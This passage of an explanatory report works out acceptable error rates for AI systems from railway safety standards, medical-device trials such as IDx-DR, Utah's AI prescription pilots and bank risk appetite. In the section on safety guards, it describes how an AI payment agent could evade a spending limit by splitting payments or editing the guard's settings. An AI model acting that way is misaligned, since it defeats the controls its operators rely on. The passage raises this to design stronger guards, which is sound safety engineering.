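The report also grades how a system uses AI, from Level A, where the AI is part of the safety system, to Level D, where engineers have separated the AI so that it can't affect the safety function. At Level D, they can use existing methods for any class of AI. At the other levels, a Class III model has no recognized route to approval. The report therefore leaves open a safety integrity level for some AI models, but a large language model would be a difficult candidate.

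A technical report gives only guidance, and the requirements are due in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

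Engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom also describe the specification as under development. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues write that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. The Copenhagen Metro's safety functions include door control, rated SIL 3, and the system that keeps trains off conflicting routes, rated SIL 4. The typical accuracy target for an AI model is 80% to 99%, which the engineers say is too low to meet the hazard rates that railways can tolerate.

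The gap is real, but accuracy and hazard rates have different units. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once every 1,000 hours and its AI detector misses 1% of obstacles. It then misses one every 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just too high for SIL 1. For SIL 4, it would have to miss fewer than 1 obstacle in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the test images resemble what the train will meet. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that even good models remain vulnerable to inputs unlike their training data, so a detector with high average accuracy could miss nearly every obstacle in a snowstorm if it was never trained on snow.

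Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argued in 2023 that AI developers should borrow from system safety engineering, which studies how a whole system can cause harm, rather than from methods for estimating when hardware parts will fail. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf criticizes developers who treat a system as safe if it does what its designers intended. For example, a self-driving car could get into the correct lane before a turn, as designed, but violate a separate safety requirement by crossing a lane boundary when this forces another driver to brake sharply.

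Khlaaf also identifies two obstacles to using SIL methods for machine learning. It is hard to set a tolerable rate for new kinds of failure that nobody can yet quantify. And many techniques that give engineers confidence in software, such as mathematical proofs about its code, don't transfer to a trained model, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The first obstacle has shrunk since 2023 because developers now publish rates for specific failures, such as those for unauthorized actions in OpenAI's system cards. But those rates apply to particular tests, and the second obstacle remains.

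Khlaaf's remedy is to define a system's operational design domain, meaning where and how it may operate. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. For a model that inspects photographs of welds, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a domain that limits image brightness, rotation to 30 degrees either way, and displacement to 5 millimeters. Engineers can test the model across that range and reject images outside it. A chatbot that accepts any question has no such boundary. A travel company can therefore make a limit much easier to test by restricting its chatbot to fares and refunds.

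Some researchers borrow the idea of graded levels without the failure rates. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's autonomy and the impact of its errors to assign one of four risk levels, from minimal to high. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, proposes working toward a framework like the graded certification used for aircraft and cars. Such grades can help a company decide where to spend its testing budget, but a grade of "medium risk" doesn't specify how many failures are too many.

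### Giving the level to a guard

Engineers can avoid certifying the model by putting a simpler device around it and assigning the safety integrity level to that device. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes two main versions. In one, a monitor detects unsafe behavior and either switches to a conventional back-up or turns the power off. In the other, a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, restricts the model to a set of safe actions. The report favors a system that tolerates failures safely over one that relies only on a better model.

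For an AI agent that pays suppliers, the guard could be a short program that rejects any payment above £1,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list. Engineers can review every line and test every rule, which they can't do with the model.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a day and attempts a forbidden one 1 time in 10,000, or about 37 times a year. If the company will tolerate one forbidden payment getting through every ten years, the guard may miss about 1 attempt in 365. Because the guard faces more than one demand a year, the hourly column of the SIL table applies. The tolerated 0.1 failures a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high for SIL 1, although 1 in 365 would fall under SIL 2 in the per-demand column. The company would do better to write "1 in 365" without a SIL label, especially since IEC 61508 concerns injury and damage to property or the environment,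 not misdirected money.

The calculation works only if the guard is independent of the model, and an AI agent can undermine that independence in ways a hot reactor can't. If the guard rejects a payment of £5,000, the agent may split it into five payments of £1,000. The guard therefore also needs a daily limit for each supplier, and the agent mustn't be able to edit the guard's settings or the approved list. If the guard is an AI model, the engineers have to justify its independence, because it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

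A guard also can't enforce a rule that nobody can write down. For example, it will let the agent pay £900 to an approved supplier that the company owes nothing. Fabrication is harder to guard against, since no short program can tell whether a sentence about refunds is true. The travel company could limit its chatbot's replies to 40 approved paragraphs. The chatbot then couldn't invent a refund rule, but it could still choose the wrong paragraph, and it would lose most of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. TR 5469 likewise warns that under tight limits the output may end up mimicking the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI.

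## How do medical device makers decide what error rate is acceptable?

A company that makes glucose meters or heart monitors has to decide for itself what risk is acceptable, whereas British safety engineers can look up the risk of death their regulator considers tolerable. ISO 14971, the main international standard on the risks of medical devices, describes how a manufacturer should make that decision but gives no numbers. Cristal Standards' *Understanding the Importance of ISO 14971* (2011), a guide to an earlier edition, lists acceptable risk levels among the things the standard doesn't specify. The current edition, which the US standards body AAMI (2019) adopted, likewise sets out a process.

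### From policy to residual risk

Device makers start with a company-wide policy on how to set criteria for acceptable risk. Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards lists this policy among management's responsibilities, so it plays roughly the same role as a bank's risk appetite statement. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, gives examples. One policy bans any device that could cause a catastrophic harm such as death, although this could keep some of the company's products off the market. Another requires the company to reduce risks as far as possible, whatever the cost. That is stricter than the British ALARP duty, which takes cost into account.

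For each product, the company then writes a plan with specific criteria, such as a limit on how often serious injuries may occur. The plan also names the people who approve risk decisions. It must exist before any other risk work begins, according to MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. The FSB likewise prefers setting thresholds before seeing any outputs.

Suppose 100,000 people each test their blood four times a day with a company's glucose meter, or 146 million tests a year. One test in 100,000 gives a dangerously high reading, and one in 100 of those readings leads the user to inject enough insulin to need hospital treatment. That makes one hospital admission per 10 million tests, or about 15 a year. The company accepts at most one per 50 million, or about 3 a year, so it has to cut the risk to a fifth of its current level.

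ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The company should first try to make the design itself safer, perhaps with a better sensor. It should then consider protective measures, such as asking the user to repeat a test after an unusual reading. Warnings in the manual come last. If these steps reduce the risk only to one hospital admission per 40 million tests, the meter still misses its criterion, but the company may then ask whether the medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk. It probably does, since people who had to guess their insulin doses would end up in hospital far more often. Finally, the company weighs all the device's residual risks together against its benefits, because 30 risks can each be acceptable and still make the device too dangerous overall.

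The standard counts benefits to a person's health, to the management of patients and to public health, but not the manufacturer's profit. A travel company that wanted to use this method for its chatbot would need a similar rule, or it could justify almost any error rate by pointing to the wages it had saved.

### How a trial supplies the number

A company usually measures a new diagnostic device's error rate in a clinical trial, and it sets the pass mark before the trial begins. One kind of pass mark, a performance goal, is a fixed value the device must reach, such as finding 85% of people with a disease. Another, a non-inferiority margin, limits how much worse the new device may be than an existing one. Regulators may accept a small loss of accuracy if the new device is, for example, quicker or less painful.

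Another sample of patients would have given a slightly different rate, so the observed rate alone isn't enough to decide whether a device has passed. Statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval around it, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated trials. Under the strict version of the test, a device passes only if even the unfavorable end of the interval meets the pass mark.

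Suppose specialists find 90% of fractures on X-rays, new software finds 88%, and the largest acceptable shortfall (the margin) is 5 percentage points. If each reads X-rays from a separate group of 400 patients with fractures, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6.3 points worse to 2.3 points better. The software fails because a shortfall of more than 5 points is still plausible. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same observed rates, the interval narrows to between 4.7 points worse and 0.7 points better, so the software passes.

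The losses allowed by non-inferiority margins can also add up. If every new version only has to come within 5 percentage points of the previous one, three updates could take the detection rate from 90% to 75% without any version failing. A company that replaces its AI model every few months should therefore also compare each new version with the original.

### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision.

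In 2017, 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease joined the trial at 10 primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same people's eyes, and graders at a specialist center in Wisconsin, who couldn't see the AI's results, decided who had more than mild disease. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial. To keep the company from influencing the outcome, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and held the results until the end.

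The goals for sensitivity and specificity covered two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. IDx had discussed both goals with the FDA in advance.

| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
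| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals, and the observed rates did. But the lower end of the sensitivity interval is 81.8%, so the trial is good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than 75% of cases but doesn't establish that the true rate is above 85%. The system found 173 of the 198 people with the disease, and it would have had to find about 180 for the lower end to be above 85%. For specificity, both the observed rate and the lower end of the interval are above the goal.

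The trial plan specified the 75% and 77.5% floors in advance, so IDx didn't change its standard afterward. Anyone who borrows the 85% for a limit has to decide whether it is the rate they hope to see or the rate they need to prove. An AI team that writes "at least 85%" without saying which could argue after every test about what the limit means.

The sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. The AI couldn't get usable images for 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. If those 10 count as missed, the AI found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Another 40 people lacked a complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if the AI had been wrong about all 40, the interval for sensitivity would still have started at 76.7%, just above the floor. A later study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, also found lower sensitivity and specificity when it included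 patients without a usable image. A chatbot's accuracy can similarly look better if its developers leave out the questions it didn't answer.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% in the trial partly to less experienced photographers and partly to the more detailed images that the graders used this time. The trial's patients were also less narrowly selected. If IDx had promised the FDA 95% based on the laboratory result, the system would have missed that target in ordinary clinics.

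### Why missing one case in eight was acceptable

The AI missed 13% of people with a disease that can blind them, but mostly in milder cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, as judged by the expert photographs. The alternative to the AI also misses many cases. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend.

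If 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have diabetic retinopathy, and half of those 200 see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 73 people get a diagnosis and 127 don't. If IDx-DR screens all 1,000, it finds about 174 cases and misses 26, and about 74 people without retinopathy get a referral they didn't need. Because an eye specialist sees everyone with a referral, a false alarm leads to an extra appointment but shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment.

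This comparison favors the AI by assuming that everyone gets screened and nobody skips the follow-up. A patient who would otherwise have had a thorough examination by a good specialist could be worse off with IDx-DR. An error rate that is acceptable in a clinic with no eye doctor can therefore be unacceptable in one that has several.

The FDA has since accepted a different balance of errors. It cleared EyeArt, a competing system, in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, gives its sensitivity as 96% and its specificity as 88%. Among the same 1,000 people, it would miss about 8 and refer 96 unnecessarily, although the figures come from a different trial and aren't strictly comparable. Most research on such systems, as *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out, measures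 diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients, so the number of people who keep their sight is still largely an inference.

### What the FDA asks of AI devices now

The FDA hasn't adopted a single error rate for AI devices. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on how makers should develop AI-enabled devices and what evidence they should submit. The FDA has yet to finalize that guidance and has put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance. It has finalized a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers model changes that the FDA can authorize in advance.

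The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In a discussion paper issued on August 18, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The FDA does not appear to have published a numeric acceptance criterion for any generative device.

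It would be hard to set an acceptable error rate for a generative device. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, reports that it has detected the disease, that it hasn't, or that the image is too poor to judge, and graders can mark the diagnosis right or wrong. A generative device might name the correct illness, invent a drug interaction and leave out a warning in one reply. Its maker would have to define which of these count as errors, and how serious each is, before a trial could measure the error rate.

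Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a second-hand account of a federal pilot, describes the government as letting makers release medical AI to patients first and show that it is safe later. If that is accurate, the pilot would reverse the order followed for IDx-DR, which was tested in a trial before release, and the evidence of safety would come from the results of patients already exposed to the devices.

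### Utah's staged pilots

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. It has used this power to allow pilots in which AI systems authorize prescriptions, with less physician review as each pilot progresses.

| Company | What the AI may do | Physicians review before issue | Physicians review after issue | Required agreement with physicians |
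|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | Start topical acne treatment | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample | At least 95% |

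The Doctronic row is based on the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which names benchmarks such as agreement with physicians but sets no passing score for them. The pilot covers 192 drugs (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*), so 250 reviews would have averaged little more than one per drug. The office has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance.

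Nolla's pilot, reported on October 5 in Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), goes further because the AI starts new treatments. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and adults with severe acne can't use it. Accounts of the review differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each early prescription and a weekly sample in the last stage. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes two independent physicians at the start and monthly audits of at least 10% at the end. It also gives the 95% figure and the requirement that the AI miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require it to block the case or pass it to a human.

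The rarer a dangerous error is, the less likely these stages are to reveal it. The table gives the chance that reviewers see at least one case, assuming that each patient gets one prescription, errors are independent, and reviewers recognize every error.

| True rate of serious errors | In 100 patients | In 500 patients | In 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
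| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Nolla's first 100 patients can therefore expose a system that is plainly bad, but usually not an error that affects one patient in 1,000. Such an error would probably be missed even after 500 patients. That may be enough testing for acne creams, where most mistakes cause irritation or delay, but it would be weak evidence for a blood thinner such as apixaban, which is on Doctronic's list.

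Sampling after that finds rare errors slowly. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20. If one in 1,000 is harmful, about 10 patients a year receive a harmful prescription, and the physician has roughly a 35% chance of checking none of those prescriptions. Complaints and reports of side effects would have to reveal the harmful prescriptions that the physician didn't check. The Utah office requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review, so the pilots have a definite response to a failure if someone notices it.

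The agreement rates have the same ambiguity as IDx-DR's goals. To exceed 98% in its first 250 requests, Legion's AI may disagree with the physician at most 4 times. With 4 disagreements, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate starts at about 96%. For the interval to start above 98%, the AI couldn't disagree even once. The hard-stop rule requires a perfect record, but its strength depends on how many of the 500 patients trigger a hard stop. If only 25 do, an AI that misses one hard stop in nine would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

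A physician's agreement with the AI also doesn't prove that the AI is right. A tired physician may approve whatever it recommends, and when the two disagree, the physician may be wrong. Nolla reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians agree with each other. If two physicians do review each early case independently, Utah could publish their agreement rate and use it as the comparison in a non-inferiority test.

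### Who counts the benefit?

The benefit-risk approach weighs a system's failure rate against its benefits, while other methods can reject a failure rate as too high without considering them. IDx-DR shows why weighing the benefits can be sensible. A regulator who looked only at its missed cases might have kept it out of clinics where most patients would otherwise have had no examination. Utah's officials reason similarly. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic's AI should need a patient's full health record, their standard of comparison was the information clinicians actually have when they renew prescriptions, rather than an ideal.

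The comparison can miss slow harms. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked in April for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension, warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look correct on its own, and a physician who saw only the AI's summary might agree with all of them. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. Such a pattern would be hardest to notice under occasional review.

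Evidence of benefit has also come later than the risk. About three months into the pilot, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Physicians still had to authorize every renewal then, so this was mostly evidence about the AI and physicians together. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Establishing safety first is reasonable, but nobody can say whether the benefits outweigh the risks until the benefits have been measured.

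The people who estimate the benefit often have a stake in the result. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer makes the first judgment about its own product. In the IDx-DR trial, that judgment was easier to trust because the FDA was involved and an outside firm held the data. In Utah, companies may propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them. The licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic, and it now has a working group that reviews proposals. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the board it has no financial interest in any company and that its task is to judge whether a company can use AI "safely enough".

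Even an accurate total of benefits and harms may not show who bears the harm. If a chatbot gives 10,000 travelers a faster answer and costs 5 of them £300 each, the company may reasonably call this a net gain, even though those 5 got nothing in return for their loss. A company that borrows the benefit-risk method should therefore decide before testing which benefits count and who has to receive them. Because an optimistic enough estimate of the benefit could justify any error rate, the company should also set a maximum rate of serious harm that applies however large the benefit is, like the upper limits HSE sets for the risk of death.

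## How can a board's sentence be converted into a failure rate for an AI system?

Banks, safety engineers and device makers each supply one part of the conversion, and each part depends on an assumption that may not hold for an AI system.

| Field | What it contributes | What it assumes | Where AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | A total, which the board divides among business lines | Losses have a common unit | Nobody can add a misled customer to a leaked record |
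| Industrial safety | A failure rate, worked back from a tolerable frequency of harm | Safeguards fail independently | A reviewer may trust the model and repeat its mistake |
| Medical devices | A pass mark, fixed before testing | The product in use is the product that passed | A supplier may change the model after release |

A company can use all three. Its board sets the number of harms it will accept in a year, and its engineers work back from that number to a failure rate, which they write down before testing.

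### The conversion

The calculation resembles the one for a safety integrity level, with customers in place of a reactor:

expected harms = uses × failure rate × share not caught × chance that an uncaught failure does harm

Suppose a bank's customer assistant has 2 million conversations a year. The directors, asked what they mean by "a low appetite for misleading customers", decide to accept at most 20 serious harms a year. They define a serious harm as a customer losing more than £1,000 because of something the assistant invented. The bank's checks catch 80% of fabrications before the customer acts on them, and 1 in 100 of the rest leads to a serious harm. The failure rate *p* then has to satisfy

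20 = 2,000,000 × *p* × 0.2 × 0.01

which gives *p* = 0.005. The assistant may fabricate in at most 0.5% of conversations, or 10,000 a year, of which 2,000 get past the checks and 20 do serious harm. If the checks catch only 40%, the limit falls to about 0.17%, although the model is the same.

The first half of the formula is straightforward: multiply the number of queries by a measured failure probability, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to predict incidents. The second half is harder because the evidence lies outside the model. To estimate the 1%, the bank would have to find uncaught fabrications in its logs and trace what the customers did next. If 5 out of 500 lost more than £1,000, the estimate would be 1%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The limit could then be anywhere from 1.5%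 down to 0.2%, and a cautious bank would choose 0.2%.

The bank also has to specify where it measures failures. The 0.5% limit applies to what the assistant writes before anyone checks it. The corresponding limit on failures that reach customers is 0.1%, which stays the same whether the checks catch 80% or 40% of them. That makes the 0.1% limit safer to present to the board, though it takes more work to measure because the failures are rarer.

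Finally, 20 is an average. Even if every estimate is right and the harms are independent, the bank will exceed 20 in about 44% of years by chance. If the directors want to stay within 20 in 95% of years, the expected number has to be about 14, which lowers the limit from 0.5% to 0.35%. The examples below keep the simpler 0.5%.

### How much credit does a human reviewer deserve?

The share caught is the easiest number in the formula to inflate, and inflating it pays off most when the claim is already high.

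| Share of fabrications caught | Limit on the assistant's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.17% |
| 25% | 0.13% |
| None | 0.10% |

A bank that assumes 90% when the truth is 80% will have twice as many serious harms as it planned for, while one that assumes 20% when the truth is 10% will have only an eighth more than planned.

Many organizations rely on people for this step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation. But reviewers often miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the bank's staff did no better, its limit would be around 0.13% to 0.15%.

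Reviewers can also do worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. The AI's explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers.

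These percentages come from medical experiments with unusually many errors, so they won't carry over directly to a bank. Checking a fee against a price list is easier than reading a mammogram, but a bank employee who sees one fabrication in 200 conversations may be less alert than a radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion in nearly one in three cases.

Reviewers who rely too much on a drafter can seem more efficient than others if a manager measures only the time spent on review. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), apparently with language models as the reviewers, those that overrated the drafter saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of extra work later.

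By 2026, regulators were also questioning how much a human check could do. Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to keep overall accountability, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that firms probably can't count on a person to check everything an AI agent does (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Firms had raised the same problem in the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026*, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

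Volume is part of the problem. Reviewing each of the assistant's 2 million conversations for two minutes would take about 67,000 hours, so the bank would need roughly 40 full-time reviewers. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues at the accounting firm EY, also states that human verification does not scale to enterprise deployment.

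Most organizations will therefore review only some outputs, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for choosing them. Reviewing an output is worth the cost if the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the share of reviewed items that are still wrong afterwards, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs a bank £4 and leaves 2% of items wrong. If an error costs £500, the bank should review anything with less than a 97.2% chance of being right. If an error costs £20, the threshold is 78%, so different kinds of answer need different thresholds. If tired reviewers leave 10% of items wrong, the £500 threshold drops to 89.2%, and an answer with a 95% chance of being right should go out unchecked.

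The rule also needs a model whose stated confidence helps predict whether its answers are right. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records. Two agents had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% with human help, one needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%, presumably because the second agent's confidence singled out its mistakes better. The result also depends on the evaluators' model of how human reviewers perform, so it holds only if real clinicians do as well as that model assumes.

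Replacing the person with an AI checker doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI judges were noticeably worse at spotting omissions from clinical notes than at spotting false statements. None of the five kinds of remedy tested made them usable for finding omissions. The physicians in Biro's experiment missed omissions and errors about equally often, so a human and an AI checker may complement each other.

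The bank can reasonably start by assuming that human review catches no errors until somebody has measured how many it catches. To measure this, the bank can add known fabrications to the normal queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and count how many they catch. It should then use the low end of the estimated catch rate, because planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. The FSB adds that reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests rewarding them for the quality of their decisions. Paying them by the number of answers they clear would discourage them from intervening.

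The measurement also goes out of date. Breeden (*Agents of change*, 2026) noted that the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. Longer tasks give a reviewer more to check, so a catch rate measured on last year's model may be too high for this year's.

### Dividing the limit

The 1% chance of harm is an average over very different fabrications. An invented opening time will rarely cost anyone £1,000, but an invented assurance that a suspicious transfer is safe easily could. The bank can divide its 20 harms among classes of fabrication and calculate a limit for each class, still assuming that the checks catch 80%.

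| What the fabrication is about | Chance of serious harm if uncaught | Harms allowed a year | Limit, as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, app features | 0.1% | 4 | 1% |
| Fees and lending terms | 2% | 12 | 0.15% |
| Fraud and lost cards | 10% | 4 | 0.01% |

Together, these limits allow more than twice as many fabrications as the single limit of 0.5%, for the same 20 harms, because being strict about fraud lets the bank be lenient about opening hours. But a limit of 0.01% is one conversation in 10,000, and the bank may find it cheaper to pass every question about fraud to a human than to show that the assistant meets that limit.

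Some failures are better expressed in money. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. Priced failures count as a cost of running the system. Each severe failure instead gets a maximum probability, and no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding it.

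A trigger set below the limit leaves room for faults. Suppose a faulty update raises the fabrication rate to 1.5% and the bank takes four weeks to find and fix it. About 4.6 serious harms would occur in those four weeks. If the assistant ran at 0.5% for the rest of the year, the year's total would be 23, which is over budget. At 0.4% it would be 19.4. The bank can therefore set its trigger at 0.4% and investigate whenever the rate goes above that, even if it is still below the limit. If the bank takes eight weeks to find and fix a fault, it needs a lower trigger.

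Vulnerable users need their own limit because an overall average can hide a higher failure rate among them. Suppose 5% of the conversations are with customers in financial difficulty, whose questions are more complicated. The assistant fabricates in 2% of their conversations and 0.4% of everyone else's, so the overall rate is 0.48%, which is within the limit. But if an uncaught fabrication has a 5% chance of seriously harming a customer in difficulty, those customers suffer 20 serious harms a year and everyone else about 15. The total is 75% over the bank's budget. To give both groups the same risk per conversation, the bank would need a limit of 0.1% for customers in difficulty and 0.5% for the rest.

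*FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, warns of a particular risk to vulnerable customers when automation replaces human support. A bank may not know which customers are vulnerable, so it may have to use proxies such as missed payments or questions about debt.

An AI system can have a low average error rate and still fail often on the harder cases. In *DelistBench* (2026), AI models filled in a database of corporate events, and a filter decided which records to accept without review. One model's accepted records had an error rate of 3.7%, but most of them were records in which nothing had happened, which are easy to get right. Among accepted records with an event, the models' error rates ranged from 44% to 71%. Another model's filter was tuned to a target error rate of 5%, but the error rate reached 6.8% on new records.

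### Other ways to choose the number

Working back from harm takes effort, and many organizations choose a number in some other way.

Matching human performance is a defensible standard when the AI replaces people who do the same task and the company has measured both on the same cases with the same definition of failure. Customers also understand this standard. But an AI system usually handles more cases. If call center staff gave wrong answers in 1% of 400,000 calls, and the assistant has the same error rate over 2 million conversations, the number of wrong answers rises from 4,000 to 20,000. The mistakes may also be less varied, because an assistant that has a fee wrong can repeat the error to everyone who asks.

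The human standard can also be too low. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. A hospital that only required an AI to match physicians on such cases would accept far more errors than it had to, so the human error rate works better as an upper limit than as the target.

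Cost-benefit analysis suits failures whose cost can be measured in money, especially when the company bears the loss. Suppose each minor fabrication costs the bank £15 in staff time. Halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% would save £150,000 a year, so an improvement costing £100,000 would be worth making. Halving it again would save only £75,000, so spending another £100,000 would be hard to justify. On those figures, 0.5% is a sensible limit for minor fabrications. The method is much weaker when customers bear the losses and the bank keeps the savings.

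Whether the calculation divides benefit by cost or subtracts cost from benefit can also change which system ranks higher. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests at $0.01 each with one that completes 90% at $0.10 each, where a correct completion is worth $1. Dividing benefit by cost ranks the first system higher, 20 to 9, although it fails on four requests out of five. Subtracting cost from benefit gives $0.19 per request for the first system and $0.80 for the second, which is the one people would want.

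Costs can also determine how sure a company should be before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the cost of releasing an unsafe model with the cost of a needless delay. If the unsafe release would cost 100 times as much, the company should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. This determines how much evidence the company needs that its model meets the limit, but the company still has to decide what failure rate counts as unsafe.

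Copying a peer's number is defensible as a temporary starting point, or as a check on a number the company has derived itself. The peer has to use the same definitions, which is less common than one might expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculated failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, while the broadest also counted missed refusals and gibberish. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse in 14.1% of cases. A company that copied a limit of 5% could accept or reject GPT-OSS depending on whether the peer had counted gibberish.

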